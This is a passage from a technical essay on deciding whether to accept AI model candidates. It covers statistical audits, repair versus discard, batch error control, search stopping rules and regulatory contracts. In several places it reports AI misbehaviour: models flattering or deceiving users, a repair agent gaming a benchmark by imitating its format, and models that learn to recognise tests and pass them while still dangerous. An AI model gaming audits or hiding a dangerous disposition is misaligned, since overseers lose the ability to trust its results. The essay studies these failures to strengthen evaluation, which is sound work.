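A less direct repair worked better. Training the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas improved the test score just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This model also did better in the separate audits. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In other experiments, improvements from training on documents about those values lasted through later reinforcement learning.

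Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that repairs can generalise. Their agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of users, and had to improve several benchmarks at once for each. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the repaired models did better than the unrepaired ones in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Repairs developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so an evaluator should ask how many different tests a developer used to guide a repair.

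These results cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The results are encouraging for common faults, but an evaluator worried about a rare catastrophic fault cannot rely on them.

Repairs can also have side effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of a method that trains a model to answer related questions consistently. Across 108 deliberately flawed models, they generally reduced cheating on tasks but made the models more likely to flatter users. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on examples of good behaviour in one area, such as privacy, increased bad behaviour in that area. General alignment tests showed no considerable increase, so an evaluator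 who relied on them could miss the damage.

### Repair or discard

Discarding a failed candidate is attractive if repairing it takes a long time. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) says the two usual repairs, additional safety training and tracing the fault to bad training data, are both slow and expensive. AI agents may make repairs faster and cheaper. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score close to that of the released model. Cheaper repairs also make it easier to keep trying until a candidate passes. Under Littlewood and Wright's preferred rule, a system that had failed nine times would need 46,239 tests in total.

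In the running example, the evaluator loses little by giving no credit for a repair. Suppose a candidate's first two tests raise flags, so the probability that it is dangerous is 96%, and the developer then retrains it. With no credit for the retraining, the candidate needs 175 clean tests to pass under the expected-value rule. If the evaluator believes that the retraining had a 90% chance of making a dangerous candidate sound and could not harm a sound one, 118 are enough. A candidate that has never been flagged needs 127, so giving this credit would reward the developer for submitting a faulty model. Withholding it adds 57 tests, which is a small burden when a sound model is worth 1,000 units.

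This calculation assumes that the tests work as well after the repair as before. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the retraining left the candidate dangerous but taught it to pass the tests as a sound one would, no run of clean results on the same tests will bring the probability of danger below that level. Accepting the candidate would then have an expected loss of about 10,000 units, compared with about 1,000 for discarding it. The evaluator would need the chance of a hidden failure to be below roughly 1 in 10,000, and none of the experiments on repairs comes close to showing that. If only the old tests are available, the evaluator should discard the candidate.

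New tests can reverse this decision. If tests of a different kind would flag a candidate with the hidden danger 10% of the time and a sound candidate 1% of the time, about 25 clean results would bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger below break-even. The evaluator should therefore keep some tests secret from the people or agents making the repair. Hiding the questions may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues found ten cases of cheating in which an agent had created training data that imitated a benchmark's format. A secret test also stops being independent once someone uses it to choose between repairs. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to make that choice and kept the simulated conversations for the final check.

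Even if the evaluator discards a failed candidate, the failure can still be evidence about its replacement. Littlewood and Wright point out that a failure may show that the development team is not very competent or that the problem is harder than expected. If the same developer trains the replacement with similar data and methods, the evaluator should assign it a higher prior probability of danger than the first candidate had.

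The choice is different for the power-grid operator whose last candidate has just failed. If discarding the model and accepting a dangerous one would be equally ruinous, the break-even probability is one half, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden failure is a minor concern. The operator should repair the model and use the remaining time to test it.

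## Preventing even one error in a batch of candidates

A developer often has several candidates to judge at once, and an error rate that looks safe for one of them can be too high for the whole batch. Suppose that a batch contains 20 dangerous candidates and that each has a 0.1% chance of passing its audit. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^20 = 2.0%.

In the running example, only four candidates are dangerous on average, which lowers the chance of an error to about 0.4%. An evaluator who doesn't trust that average has to plan for 20 dangerous candidates. The same arithmetic applies to successive releases, except that the evaluator may not know in advance how many decisions there will be.

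The expected-value rule needs no correction for batch size. Losses add up across candidates, so if the candidates are independent, the evaluator can judge each one separately. A candidate accepted under that rule after 127 clean tests has about a 1 in 720,000 chance of being dangerous, and 16 such acceptances carry a combined risk of about 1 in 45,000. An evaluator who instead wants to cap the chance of even one catastrophic error in the batch has to set a stricter risk limit for each candidate.

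### Two ways to count errors

The familywise error rate is the chance of making at least one error of a given kind in the whole batch. False acceptances and false rejections have separate familywise rates. If one false acceptance is enough to cause ruin, the rate for false acceptances is the one to limit.

Researchers who test thousands of hypotheses often prefer to limit the false discovery rate, because they can tolerate some mistakes. *Asymptotically optimal sequential FDR and pFDR control* (He and Bartroff, 2019) defines this rate as the expected share of errors among the hypotheses a procedure picks out, counting the share as zero if it picks out none. For an evaluator choosing which candidates to accept, it is the expected share of dangerous models among those accepted.

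The false discovery rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. An evaluator who accepts 20 candidates from every batch, exactly one of them dangerous, has a false discovery rate of 5% but a familywise error rate of 100%. A developer could also lower the false discovery rate by adding obviously sound candidates to the batch. If one of 10 accepted models is dangerous, accepting 90 more sound ones reduces the dangerous share from 10% to 1%, but the dangerous model does the same harm.

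The familywise rate can be as large as the false discovery rate multiplied by the number of candidates, as He and Bartroff show. With 20 candidates, a 0.1% limit on the false discovery rate therefore guarantees only a 2% limit on the chance of any false acceptance. Bartroff and He also find that, as the limits become very strict, the same stopping rules are close to optimal for both measures. Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the familywise rate would therefore save few tests.

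Controlling the false discovery rate suits errors that can be corrected. A company choosing among customer-service models, for example, can tolerate a few bad ones if it can replace them later. But if it tests for evidence that a model is dangerous, the "discoveries" are the models it discards, and controlling the rate limits the share of sound models among them.

### Splitting the limit equally

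The simplest way to control the familywise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among 20 candidates at or below β, the evaluator gives each candidate a limit of β/20. These limits add up to β, so the total risk cannot exceed β, just as when a lifetime limit is divided among releases.

With the running example's flag rates, the correction adds

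ln(20) / ln(0.99 / 0.90) = 31.4

clean tests per candidate, or about 32. A candidate with no flags needs 145 tests to meet a limit of one in a million by itself and 177 if that limit covers a batch of 20. In a batch of 1,000 it would need 218. Sound candidates are sometimes flagged and have to make up for it, so their average rises by more, from about 194 tests to 236. For 16 sound candidates that comes to about 670 extra tests.

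With the weaker test, which flags dangerous candidates only 2% of the time, an equal split across 20 candidates would add about 295 clean tests to each audit.

### Relaxing the limit after each decision

Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, improve on the equal split with a procedure they call sequential Holm, after a method that Sture Holm published in 1979 for fixed samples. It controls both familywise rates at the same time. Each candidate has its own running total, as in the SPRT. Let β be the limit on any false acceptance in the batch and α the limit on any false rejection. If the evaluator has so far accepted *a* of the 20 candidates and discarded *r*, the procedure is as follows:

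1. Test every undecided candidate once per round, until some total falls to ln(β / (20 − *a*)) or rises to ln((20 − *r*) / α).
2. If the lowest total has reached the acceptance limit, accept that candidate and increase *a* by one. Compare the next-lowest total with the new, looser limit, and continue until a candidate fails to reach it.
3. Discard candidates in the same way, starting from the highest total and increasing *r* each time.
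4. Return to step 1 if any candidates remain.

The first acceptance has to meet the Bonferroni limit of β/20, the second only β/19, and the last of 20 the full β. Even though the limit loosens as more models pass, the chance of accepting any dangerous candidate stays at or below β. Every candidate accepted before the first false acceptance was sound, so if there were *a* of them, the batch contains at most 20 − *a* dangerous candidates. The limit at that point, β/(20 − *a*), is therefore no looser than β divided by the number of dangerous candidates. Adding up this risk over all the dangerous candidates gives at most β.

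The savings are modest. Candidates with no flags all reach the acceptance limit in the same round, so the looser limits help only candidates that have fallen behind. If three candidates pass at the 177th test, a candidate with one flag can pass after 200 tests instead of 202. If the evaluator eventually accepts 16 candidates, the procedure saves each of them at most about eight tests on average, out of 236. In Bartroff and Song's simulations with 20 candidates and much looser limits, the procedure needed 5% to 10% fewer tests than an equal split. An evaluator who finds the procedure hard to explain or audit could reasonably use the equal split instead.

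### Setting the two limits separately

The two errors need not have the same limit, and different candidates pay for each. Xing and Fellouris (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing with Asynchronous Decisions*, show that when each candidate stops on its own, the time needed to accept a sound candidate depends mainly on the limit on false acceptances. The time needed to discard a dangerous one depends mainly on the limit on false rejections. Under strict limits, the average numbers of tests are roughly

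ln(20/β) / 0.071 for a sound candidate, and

ln(20/α) / 0.144 for a dangerous one,

where 0.071 and 0.144 are the average amounts by which one test moves the total in the right direction in the running example.

The averages in the table are for a batch of 16 sound and 4 dangerous candidates, and they allow for the overshoot at the last test. The evaluator limits the probability of each ruinous error to one in a million across the whole batch, and the probability of a recoverable error to 5% for each candidate.

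| Ruinous error | Tests per sound candidate | Tests per dangerous candidate | Tests for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance only | 230 | 27 | 3,800 |
| False rejection only | 43 | 116 | 1,150 |
| Both | 236 | 123 | 4,300 |

Protecting against false rejection takes fewer tests here because the evaluator must gather strong evidence of danger for only four candidates. If the evaluator already protects against false acceptance, adding an equally strict limit on false rejection takes only about 13% more tests.

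That is encouraging for the power-grid operator, as long as there is time to run the 177 tests needed even for a candidate with no flags.

### Stopping alone or together

In the designs described so far, each candidate leaves the audit as soon as its own result is clear. Xing and Fellouris compare this design with two others. In one, all candidates stop at the same time, which suits a decision that depends on the whole set of results. In the other, the evaluator decides on each candidate separately but uses the results from all of them, and keeps testing candidates even after deciding on them.

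Stopping all the audits together takes more tests because the slowest candidate determines how long they last. The basic version, the Intersection rule, continues every audit until all the totals are outside their limits in the same round. If the probability of each type of error is capped at one in a million for the whole batch, the slowest of the 16 sound candidates in the running example takes about 350 tests on average. Testing all 20 candidates for that long takes about 7,000 tests, compared with 4,300 if each audit stops on its own.

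Bartroff and Song simulated 100,000 batches in which ten candidates had a flag rate of 40% and ten had a rate of 60%. They set familywise error limits of 5% for wrongly choosing the higher rate and 20% for wrongly choosing the lower one.

| Design | Average tests for the batch | Error rate, limit 5% | Error rate, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Holm | 1,273 | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Equal split, each stops alone | 1,337 | 2.2% | 7.3% |
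| Holm with a fixed number of tests | 3,040 | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| All stop together | 3,406 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Stopping together needed even more tests than fixing the number of tests in advance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stopping together, because some of the extra tests went into bringing its error rates far below the limits.

If testing must stop for all candidates at the same time, the Intersection rule is asymptotically optimal for an evaluator who will not tolerate even one error of either kind, as Song and Fellouris (2016) prove in *Sequential Multiple Testing with Generalized Error Control*. As the limits on the two error probabilities approach zero, the ratio of the rule's average length to the shortest possible average approaches 1. When scores are normally distributed and equally informative for every candidate, and the two limits are equal, any plan with a fixed number of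 tests eventually needs at least twice as many tests as the Intersection rule uses on average. The standard fixed plan needs about four times as many.

Song and Fellouris also study rules that tolerate a few errors. When the error limits are strict, tolerating up to k − 1 errors of any kind divides the length of the audit by at least k. This doesn't help if the first false acceptance is ruinous, but their "Leap rule" can forbid any false acceptance while tolerating, for example, two false rejections. The evaluator can then discard one or two candidates that look sound but are slow to reach the acceptance limit, and stop once all the other sound-looking candidates have reached it and the evidence against the dangerous-looking ones is strong enough.

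In the running example, giving up on the two slowest candidates would shorten the audit from about 350 rounds to about 300. That saves around 1,000 tests, but it may discard two sound models worth 1,000 units each. The Leap rule therefore makes sense under a deadline, but not if the only aim is to save on testing.

A ratio that approaches 1 can still hide a large and growing number of extra tests. Liu and Song (2026), in *Sequential Multiple Testing*, close this gap for several rules that stop all candidates together, including the Intersection rule. They prove that the number of extra rounds stays bounded as the limits tighten, and they derive a better estimate of the shortest possible average length. For equally informative candidates it is

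L/κ + h√L / κ^(3/2),

where L is ln(1/limit), κ is the average evidence from one test, and h measures how far the unluckiest candidate is likely to fall behind. Earlier theory had only the first term. With 20 sound candidates, normally distributed scores and a limit of one in a million, the second term adds about 71% to the estimate. An evaluator who budgeted with the older formula would run out of time.

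In Liu and Song's simulations with 20 and 50 candidates, the older formula's error kept growing as the limit tightened, while the new formula's error seemed to level off. Their proof for separate limits on the two errors requires both limits to shrink at the same rate, so it is less helpful to an evaluator who tightens only one.

### Learning from the other candidates

Xing and Fellouris show that, for independent candidates and strict limits, using every candidate's results in each decision shortens the audit appreciably only if the evaluator knows something beforehand about how many candidates are dangerous. Suppose a developer knows that an intruder has tampered with exactly one of 20 models. Strong evidence against one model then helps to clear the other 19. The evaluator can accept a model once its total is far enough below the highest total in the batch, and discard a model once its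 total is far enough above the second-highest. With the running example's flag rates and a limit of one in a million, a sound model would need about 80 tests on average instead of 236.

The gains in their simulations were smaller, partly because their tests were equally informative about both kinds of candidate. With ten candidates and a known number of dangerous ones, their rule took up to 82% as long as separate SPRTs at a 1% error limit, and up to 65% as long at a limit of 1 in 100 million. In theory the figure approaches 50%. When the evaluator knew only that between three and seven candidates were dangerous, the rule was faster than separate SPRTs only if the true number was three or seven. The rule minimizes the time to each decision, not the number of tests, because the evaluator keeps testing candidates after deciding on them.

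Relying on a count of tampered models is dangerous when a false acceptance is ruinous. If the intruder had tampered with two models, the rule for exactly one, with equal limits on the two errors, would be certain to accept one of them. One tampered model's total would eventually fall far enough below the other's that the evaluator would take it as proof that the model was sound. An evaluator who doesn't know the number for certain should judge each candidate on its own results, using the rest of the batch only to estimate how common dangerous candidates are.

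### Flaws that all the candidates share

Candidates in one batch are often related. For example, the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared a checkpoint. An evaluator may also run the same prompts on every model. Shared checkpoints and shared prompts can each make the candidates' results correlated.

The Bonferroni correction remains valid however the candidates' results are related, though correlation can make it stricter than necessary. If 20 dangerous candidates each have a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 2% if no two ever pass together, slightly less if they are independent, and only 0.1% if they always pass or fail together. Bartroff and Song prove that their procedure also remains valid however the results are related. In simulations of two to six candidates with correlations as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, its two error rates never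 exceeded 2.9% and 11.4%, against limits of 5% and 20%. The other papers' optimality results assume independent candidates.

This protection depends on each candidate's own audit working as intended. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 20 candidates inherited a hidden danger from a common base model, one that never produces a flag. If they had, the tests would pass most of the batch. The chance of a false acceptance would therefore be about 1 in 1,000, even if the evaluator had set a limit of one in a million. Dividing that limit by 20, or by 20,000, would make no difference.

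Accepting fewer models doesn't reduce the risk of a shared danger either. If each candidate had a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden danger, accepting one instead of 16 would cut the risk from about 1.6% to 0.1%. If any danger would be shared by all of them, the risk is 0.1% either way. A shared flaw also undermines the grid operator's precaution of keeping a second sound candidate in reserve, since both models would fail for the same reason.

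If the shared flaw occasionally shows up in tests, the evaluator can look for it by combining results across the batch. Suppose it causes an unmistakable failure once in 1,000 tests, of a kind that sound models never produce. One audit of 177 tests has only a 16% chance of revealing it, but twenty such audits, with 3,540 tests in total, have a 97% chance. After one such failure, the evaluator should reconsider the whole batch, including the candidates that have already passed.

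This works only if the tests differ from one candidate to the next. Running the same 177 prompts on 20 closely related models may provide little more evidence about their common origin than running them on one. If the evaluator fears a flaw that none of the available tests can trigger, finding a new kind of test, or including candidates with a different base model and different training data, would be better than tightening the limits.

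## Drawing new candidates until one passes

If every candidate in a batch fails, the developer can discard them all and train more. Suppose one training attempt in ten produces a sound model, and an audit gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the model is sound or dangerous. The developer accepts the first model that passes. Out of 100 candidates, about 9 of the 10 sound ones will pass, and so will about 9 of the 90 dangerous ones. An accepted model therefore has a 50% chance of being sound, and the developer must audit an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, candidates to find one that passes.

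### Discarding failures or training them away

The developer could save effort by penalizing models during training for failing the audit, but this may make the audit useless. If a small change to a dangerous model's weights is enough to make it pass, training will probably find that change, because it is much easier than making the model sound. Every candidate would then pass, but still only 10% would be sound.

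The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule if the attempts are independent, but the 10% figure is a guess about how training behaves. That guess fits Anthropic's experience with fictional dilemmas, where training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Training against a test is sometimes better than discarding the candidates that fail it, because training can also raise the share of sound models. An increase from 10% to 60%, for example, would make training the better choice even if every candidate then passed the test. This could happen if a developer applied the penalty early, before the model was capable enough to fake good behaviour. But the developer would need a different test to detect the increase, because every candidate would pass the original one.

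Some methods combine selection and training. A common one generates several answers to a prompt, keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, and trains the model on it. Africa and Mani tried this on models that earlier training had made broadly misaligned. Misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, by about half a percentage point, but the effect depended on the kind of flaw the model started with. Training on answers selected this way changes the model's alignment, so the developer should audit the model again.

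### More tests for each candidate

A 50% chance of danger is far too high if accepting a dangerous model would be ruinous. The developer can lower that chance by requiring each candidate to pass several independent tests, each right 90% of the time.

| Tests a candidate must pass | Chance that an accepted model is sound | Candidates needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 11.1 |
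| 3 | 98.8% | 13.6 |
| 6 | 99.998% | 18.8 |

Six tests are enough to bring the probability of danger below the running example's break-even point of 1 in 10,001. The number of candidates grows slowly because sound ones usually pass.

This arithmetic depends on a good test and a reasonable share of sound models. If only 1% of candidates are sound, and sound ones are just twice as likely to pass, an accepted model has about a 2% chance of being sound. Combining weak tests helps in principle. If sound models pass each test 80% of the time and dangerous ones 40%, requiring a model to pass seven independent tests would raise that chance to 56%, but the developer would have to train about 270 candidates on average to find one that passed them all. That might be possible for small models or cheap variations on one model, but hardly for frontier models trained from scratch.

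### Attempts that fail together

A more serious objection is that the attempts are unlikely to be independent. The same people usually design them, using similar data and methods, so it is possible that none of them can produce a sound model.

Suppose the share of sound models is equally likely to be 20% or zero. The average is still 10%, and a first candidate that passes the single 90% test is still sound with probability 50%. But a developer who keeps drawing until one passes does worse. If the share is 20%, the accepted model is sound 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26). If the share is zero, a candidate still eventually passes, because the test passes one dangerous model in ten, and the accepted model is certain to be dangerous. The overall chance of accepting a sound model is therefore half of 69%, or about 35%.

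The chance that a passing model is sound also falls with the number of candidates rejected before it, from 34% after five rejections to 3% after twenty. An evaluator who sees only the passing model's results would miss this, so a developer should have to report every candidate it trained and rejected.

If no sound models exist and the evaluator keeps drawing candidates until one passes, a stricter audit only delays a false acceptance. The evaluator can limit this risk by capping the number of candidates in advance. If each dangerous candidate has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of passing, a search of up to 100 candidates has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting a dangerous one, whatever the share of sound models.

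### When to give up

An evaluator with a prior for the share of sound models can also work out when to abandon the search. Another candidate is worth drawing only if

(chance that it is sound and passes) × V − (chance that it is dangerous and passes) × L_FA > c,

where V is the value of a sound model, L_FA is the loss from a false acceptance and c is the average cost of training and auditing one candidate. Each rejection makes it more likely that the method never works, so the left-hand side keeps falling. Once it drops below c it stays there, and the evaluator can stop without looking further ahead.

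The table uses the running example's losses, so V is 1,000 units and L_FA is ten million. The audit passes 95% of sound candidates and one in a million dangerous ones. The share of sound models is again equally likely to be 20% or zero.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the method can work | Estimated share of sound models | Expected gain from one more candidate, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
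| 0 | 50% | 10% | 86 units |
| 3 | 35% | 6.9% | 57 units |
| 4 | 30% | 6.0% | 48 units |
| 10 | 11% | 2.2% | 11 units |
| 14 | 5% | 1.0% | less than 0 |

If each candidate costs 50 units, the developer should stop after four rejections. After fourteen rejections, the search should end even if new candidates cost nothing, because a fifteenth that passed would have more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being dangerous. A developer who wrongly treated the attempts as independent would expect a gain of 86 units from each new attempt and never stop.

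The evaluator could continue past the fourteenth rejection with a stricter audit, which takes few extra tests if the tests are informative. A better option is to treat the rejections as evidence against the training method and try a different one, which helps only if the new method doesn't share the old one's weakness. As with repairs, the final decision should rest on tests that nobody used to choose the method.

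### Picking the best of a group

The best-known problem in optimal stopping is the secretary problem, in which an interviewer sees a known number of applicants in random order. After each interview, the interviewer knows only how the applicant ranks against earlier ones and must hire or reject them immediately. With many applicants, the strategy most likely to find the best one is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all the previous ones. This succeeds about 37% of the time.

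Szajowski (2022), in *Sequential selections with minimization of failure*, adds separate penalties for choosing the wrong applicant and for choosing nobody. If a success is worth 1, a wrong choice costs β and no choice costs γ, the share to skip approaches

e^(−(1 + γ) / (1 + β))

as the number of applicants grows. The table gives the results for three sets of penalties.

| Penalties | Share skipped | Chooses the best | Chooses a wrong one | Chooses nobody |
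|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| 1 for a wrong choice | 61% | 30% | 9% | 61% |
| 1 for choosing nobody | 14% | 27% | 59% | 14% |

A larger penalty for a false acceptance moves the threshold later, so the evaluator waits longer and usually accepts nothing, while a power-grid operator who must end up with a model has to start accepting early. If the formula also holds for a penalty of 10,000, an evaluator should skip 99.99% of the candidates and would choose the best about once in 10,000 searches.

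The secretary problem is a poor guide to auditing because it aims to find the best of a group. If all the candidates are dangerous, the best of them is dangerous too, and the evaluator can't learn that from a ranking. If several are sound, the evaluator loses little by accepting the second best. Ranking candidates by test score could even be harmful, since the model best at recognising tests may score highest. A developer also doesn't normally have to decide at once, because it can keep rejected models in storage.

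### Paying for each draw

Search theory in economics comes closer to the developer's problem. The searcher pays a cost c to see each new option and can return to any earlier one. As Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, explain, the best rule is simple if the searcher knows how the values are distributed. With y as the best value so far and X as the next one, the searcher should continue while

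E[max(X − y, 0)] > c.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the searcher should stop at the first value of 0.8 or more, which takes five draws on average. In a pass-or-fail audit with a known share of sound models, the expected gain from continuing stays the same until a candidate passes. The developer should therefore either not start or continue until a candidate passes. A rule for abandoning the search makes sense only if the developer is learning about the share of sound models along the way.

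When a developer learns about its training method from the models it draws, the best stopping rule may not be a single cutoff. Suppose a poor method produces models worth 10 or 20 units with equal probability, and a good one produces models worth 50 or 100 with equal probability. Each draw costs 10 units, and the developer doesn't know which method it has. If the first model is worth 20, the method must be the poor one, and the developer should stop because another draw can't produce anything better. If the first model is worth 50, the method must be the good one, and the developer should draw again because the expected gain is 25 units, more than the draw costs.

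Lehrer and Li distinguish the effect of a better fallback, which makes further search less valuable, from the effect of good news about the distribution, which can make it more valuable. They study a searcher who sees the exact value of a draw only when it beats the best so far, and otherwise learns only that it didn't. If there are two possible distributions and the differences between them meet certain conditions, a cutoff rule is again optimal and the number of draws has a fixed upper limit. The 20-or-50 example violates those conditions. Coarser information helps because a disappointing draw can no longer reveal a detail that makes the searcher more optimistic about later draws.

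When a search ends at the first pass and each rejection reveals only that the candidate failed, rejections can only make the developer less optimistic about later candidates, so the rule for giving up can be simple. A developer who also studies how each candidate failed may find a near miss encouraging and have good reason to continue past the point where that rule would end the search.

### Proving that a search has gone far enough

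Companies use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, a job or a home. Retraining such a model with different random choices can produce one that is about as accurate but treats racial or other groups more equally. A company can always train one more model, so it needs a defensible place to stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) consider how a company could convince a court that it had searched long enough.

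Their rule multiplies two upper limits, one on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far and one on the size of the improvement. The company stops when the product is below the cost of a model divided by the value of a unit of improvement. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance of improvement is

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted chance that this limit is ever wrong. With δ at 5%, the limit is 44% after 10 models, 11% after 60 and 1% after 1,000. It holds at every moment of the search, so the company can check it after each model. Without further assumptions, the limit on the size of the improvement is the whole remaining gap between the groups. If the company can assume that better models are no more common than worse ones at the favourable end of the range, this halves.

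Hays and colleagues tested the rule on lending, employment and mortgage data. In every case, the true expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. Their rule generally continued for tens of models longer than a company with full information would have, and for even longer on the mortgage data.

The same formula can give an upper limit on the chance that the next candidate passes an audit when all the earlier ones have failed. It doesn't need a prior for the share of sound models, but it holds only if each candidate comes independently from one fixed training procedure. A developer who changes that procedure after each failure can't use it.

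The guarantee also requires many candidates. If a sound model is worth 1,000 units and each candidate costs 50, the developer can stop when the chance of a pass is below 5%. Using the formula, the developer can establish this only after 158 rejections, having spent 7,900 units, nearly eight times the value of a sound model. Hays and colleagues could afford long searches because their models cost about $0.00004 each to train. The developer of an expensive model needs either a prior, even a rough one, or a fixed budget.

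Even when models are easy to produce, a certificate that further search would achieve little does not show whether the best model found is acceptable. When the risk is catastrophic, the certificate may be a reason to stop and accept none of the models.

### Developers who choose what to submit

The calculations so far treat candidates as random draws, but developers choose which models to submit and may know more about those models than the evaluator does. A regulator's rules therefore affect the share of submitted candidates that are dangerous.

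*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with drug trials. A company pays $10 million for a trial that gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval and an effective one an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million. If companies tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

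A bad submission is profitable whenever

(chance of a false acceptance) × (profit if accepted) > (cost of applying).

The same condition applies to a developer who keeps submitting new dangerous models until one passes, if the cost of each submission includes training the model. A fixed significance level of 5% therefore gives no protection when the profit is more than 20 times that cost.

Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. If the regulator requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and submitting it is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. Under a looser rule that requires only one success in two trials, the threshold falls to $1 billion. They warn that proposals to relax the standard of evidence often ignore this effect.

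### Contracts that make bad submissions unprofitable

The remedy in their paper is to have the developer pay for the tests and receive a licence to earn up to a limit that depends on the strength of the evidence. A developer can't expect to profit from submitting a bad product if the expected limit for every such product is no larger than the cost of the tests. The limit divided by the cost is then an e-value, the equivalent of an e-process for a test with a fixed end. Every contract that removes the incentive to submit bad products has this form, and any e-value can be used to write one.

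In the running example, the regulator could multiply the licence by 1.1 for each clean test and by 0.1 for each flag, the same factors as for the gambler's wealth. A developer that paid $1 million for 50 tests could then earn up to $117 million if all were clean, or up to about $11 million with one flag. A dangerous model has only a 0.5% chance of 50 clean tests. Its licence averages $1 million over all possible results, which is what the developer paid, so the developer can't expect a profit from it.

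Bates and colleagues prove that these contracts are the best choice for a regulator who wants to protect against the worst possible mix of applicants. If almost all potential applicants have bad products, a contract that attracts them does more harm than good, and deterring them avoids that harm. Risk-averse developers with bad products will also stay away, though some with good products may too.

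A developer may also choose when to stop testing. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a contract with a single payment at the end deters bad submissions under every stopping strategy if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. Under such a contract, a developer with a bad product can't expect a profit, even by waiting for a lucky streak before stopping.

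The regulator can instead pay in stages. If it pays r_j when the evidence first reaches level a_j, the contract deters bad products as long as

r_1/a_1 + r_2/a_2 + … ≤ the entry cost,

because, by Ville's inequality, a bad product reaches level a_j with a probability of at most 1/a_j. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow $10 million of profit at an evidence level of 10 and another $900 million at a level of 100. For an AI model, the first stage might be a release to a few customers. Chugg and colleagues assume that the regulator can't take back earlier rewards, which is realistic for a release that nobody can undo. If even a limited release could be ruinous, the evidence for the first stage must already be strong enough for a full acceptance.

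Developers may also have to describe their product before the tests. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a careless contract rewards lying. Suppose the evidence is one noisy measurement, a useless product has a true effect of zero, and the developer reports an expected effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, a reward based on the usual likelihood ratio pays 1.87 times the cost of the test on average, so the developer can profit from a useless product by understating the noise. Ramdas constructs contracts that remain valid whatever the noise, and under which developers with good products earn the most by reporting honestly.

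These contracts assume that the regulator can verify the experiment, and Ramdas considers deliberate manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". This is a serious limitation for AI audits because a developer that has trained its model on the test questions, or a model that recognises tests, can produce clean results much more often than the contract assumes. The developer of a dangerous model may then have a large expected profit.

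### Stricter tests and honest mistakes

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let developers choose the size of the trial as well as whether to run one. They find a critical significance level that depends on costs and revenue. Below it, nobody submits a product worse than the existing standard, so the regulator makes no false acceptances. In their model, the best level is never below the critical one, because making the test even stricter can only reduce the number of good products the regulator approves.

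Hossain and colleagues use rough public figures for drug development and find that the common 5% level is close to the critical level for drugs with median revenue. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%.

Setting a standard for AI models this way would be dangerous. In the theory, developers know how good their products are, so those with bad ones don't submit them. But an AI developer may believe that a dangerous model is sound. No fee will deter such a developer, so the false acceptances that the theory rules out will occur. The case for a strict test then depends on how many submissions are honest mistakes.

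Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study developers who are uncertain about their own products. A developer that pays to enter must think it has a reasonable chance of approval, so it can't think its product is too likely to be bad. Suppose entry costs 10% of the profit from approval and the test passes 1% of bad products. A developer that cares only about expected profit will enter if it sees at least a 10% chance of approval. It must then believe the product has at most a 91% chance of being bad, and at most 9% of approvals would be wrong.

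That is far too many if one wrong approval would be ruinous. The limit would fall to the running example's break-even point only if the test passed no more than about 1 in 90,000 bad products. If entry costs 0.1% of the profit, the test could pass only 1 in 10 million. These figures assume that developers judge their own products correctly on average, so the test would have to be stricter still if developers were overconfident.

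### What a fee or a fine cannot cover

A contract that makes dangerous submissions unprofitable protects the regulator from being exploited but doesn't limit the harm from a dangerous model that passes. The developer loses at most its fee and the cost of training, while the public may lose ten million units.

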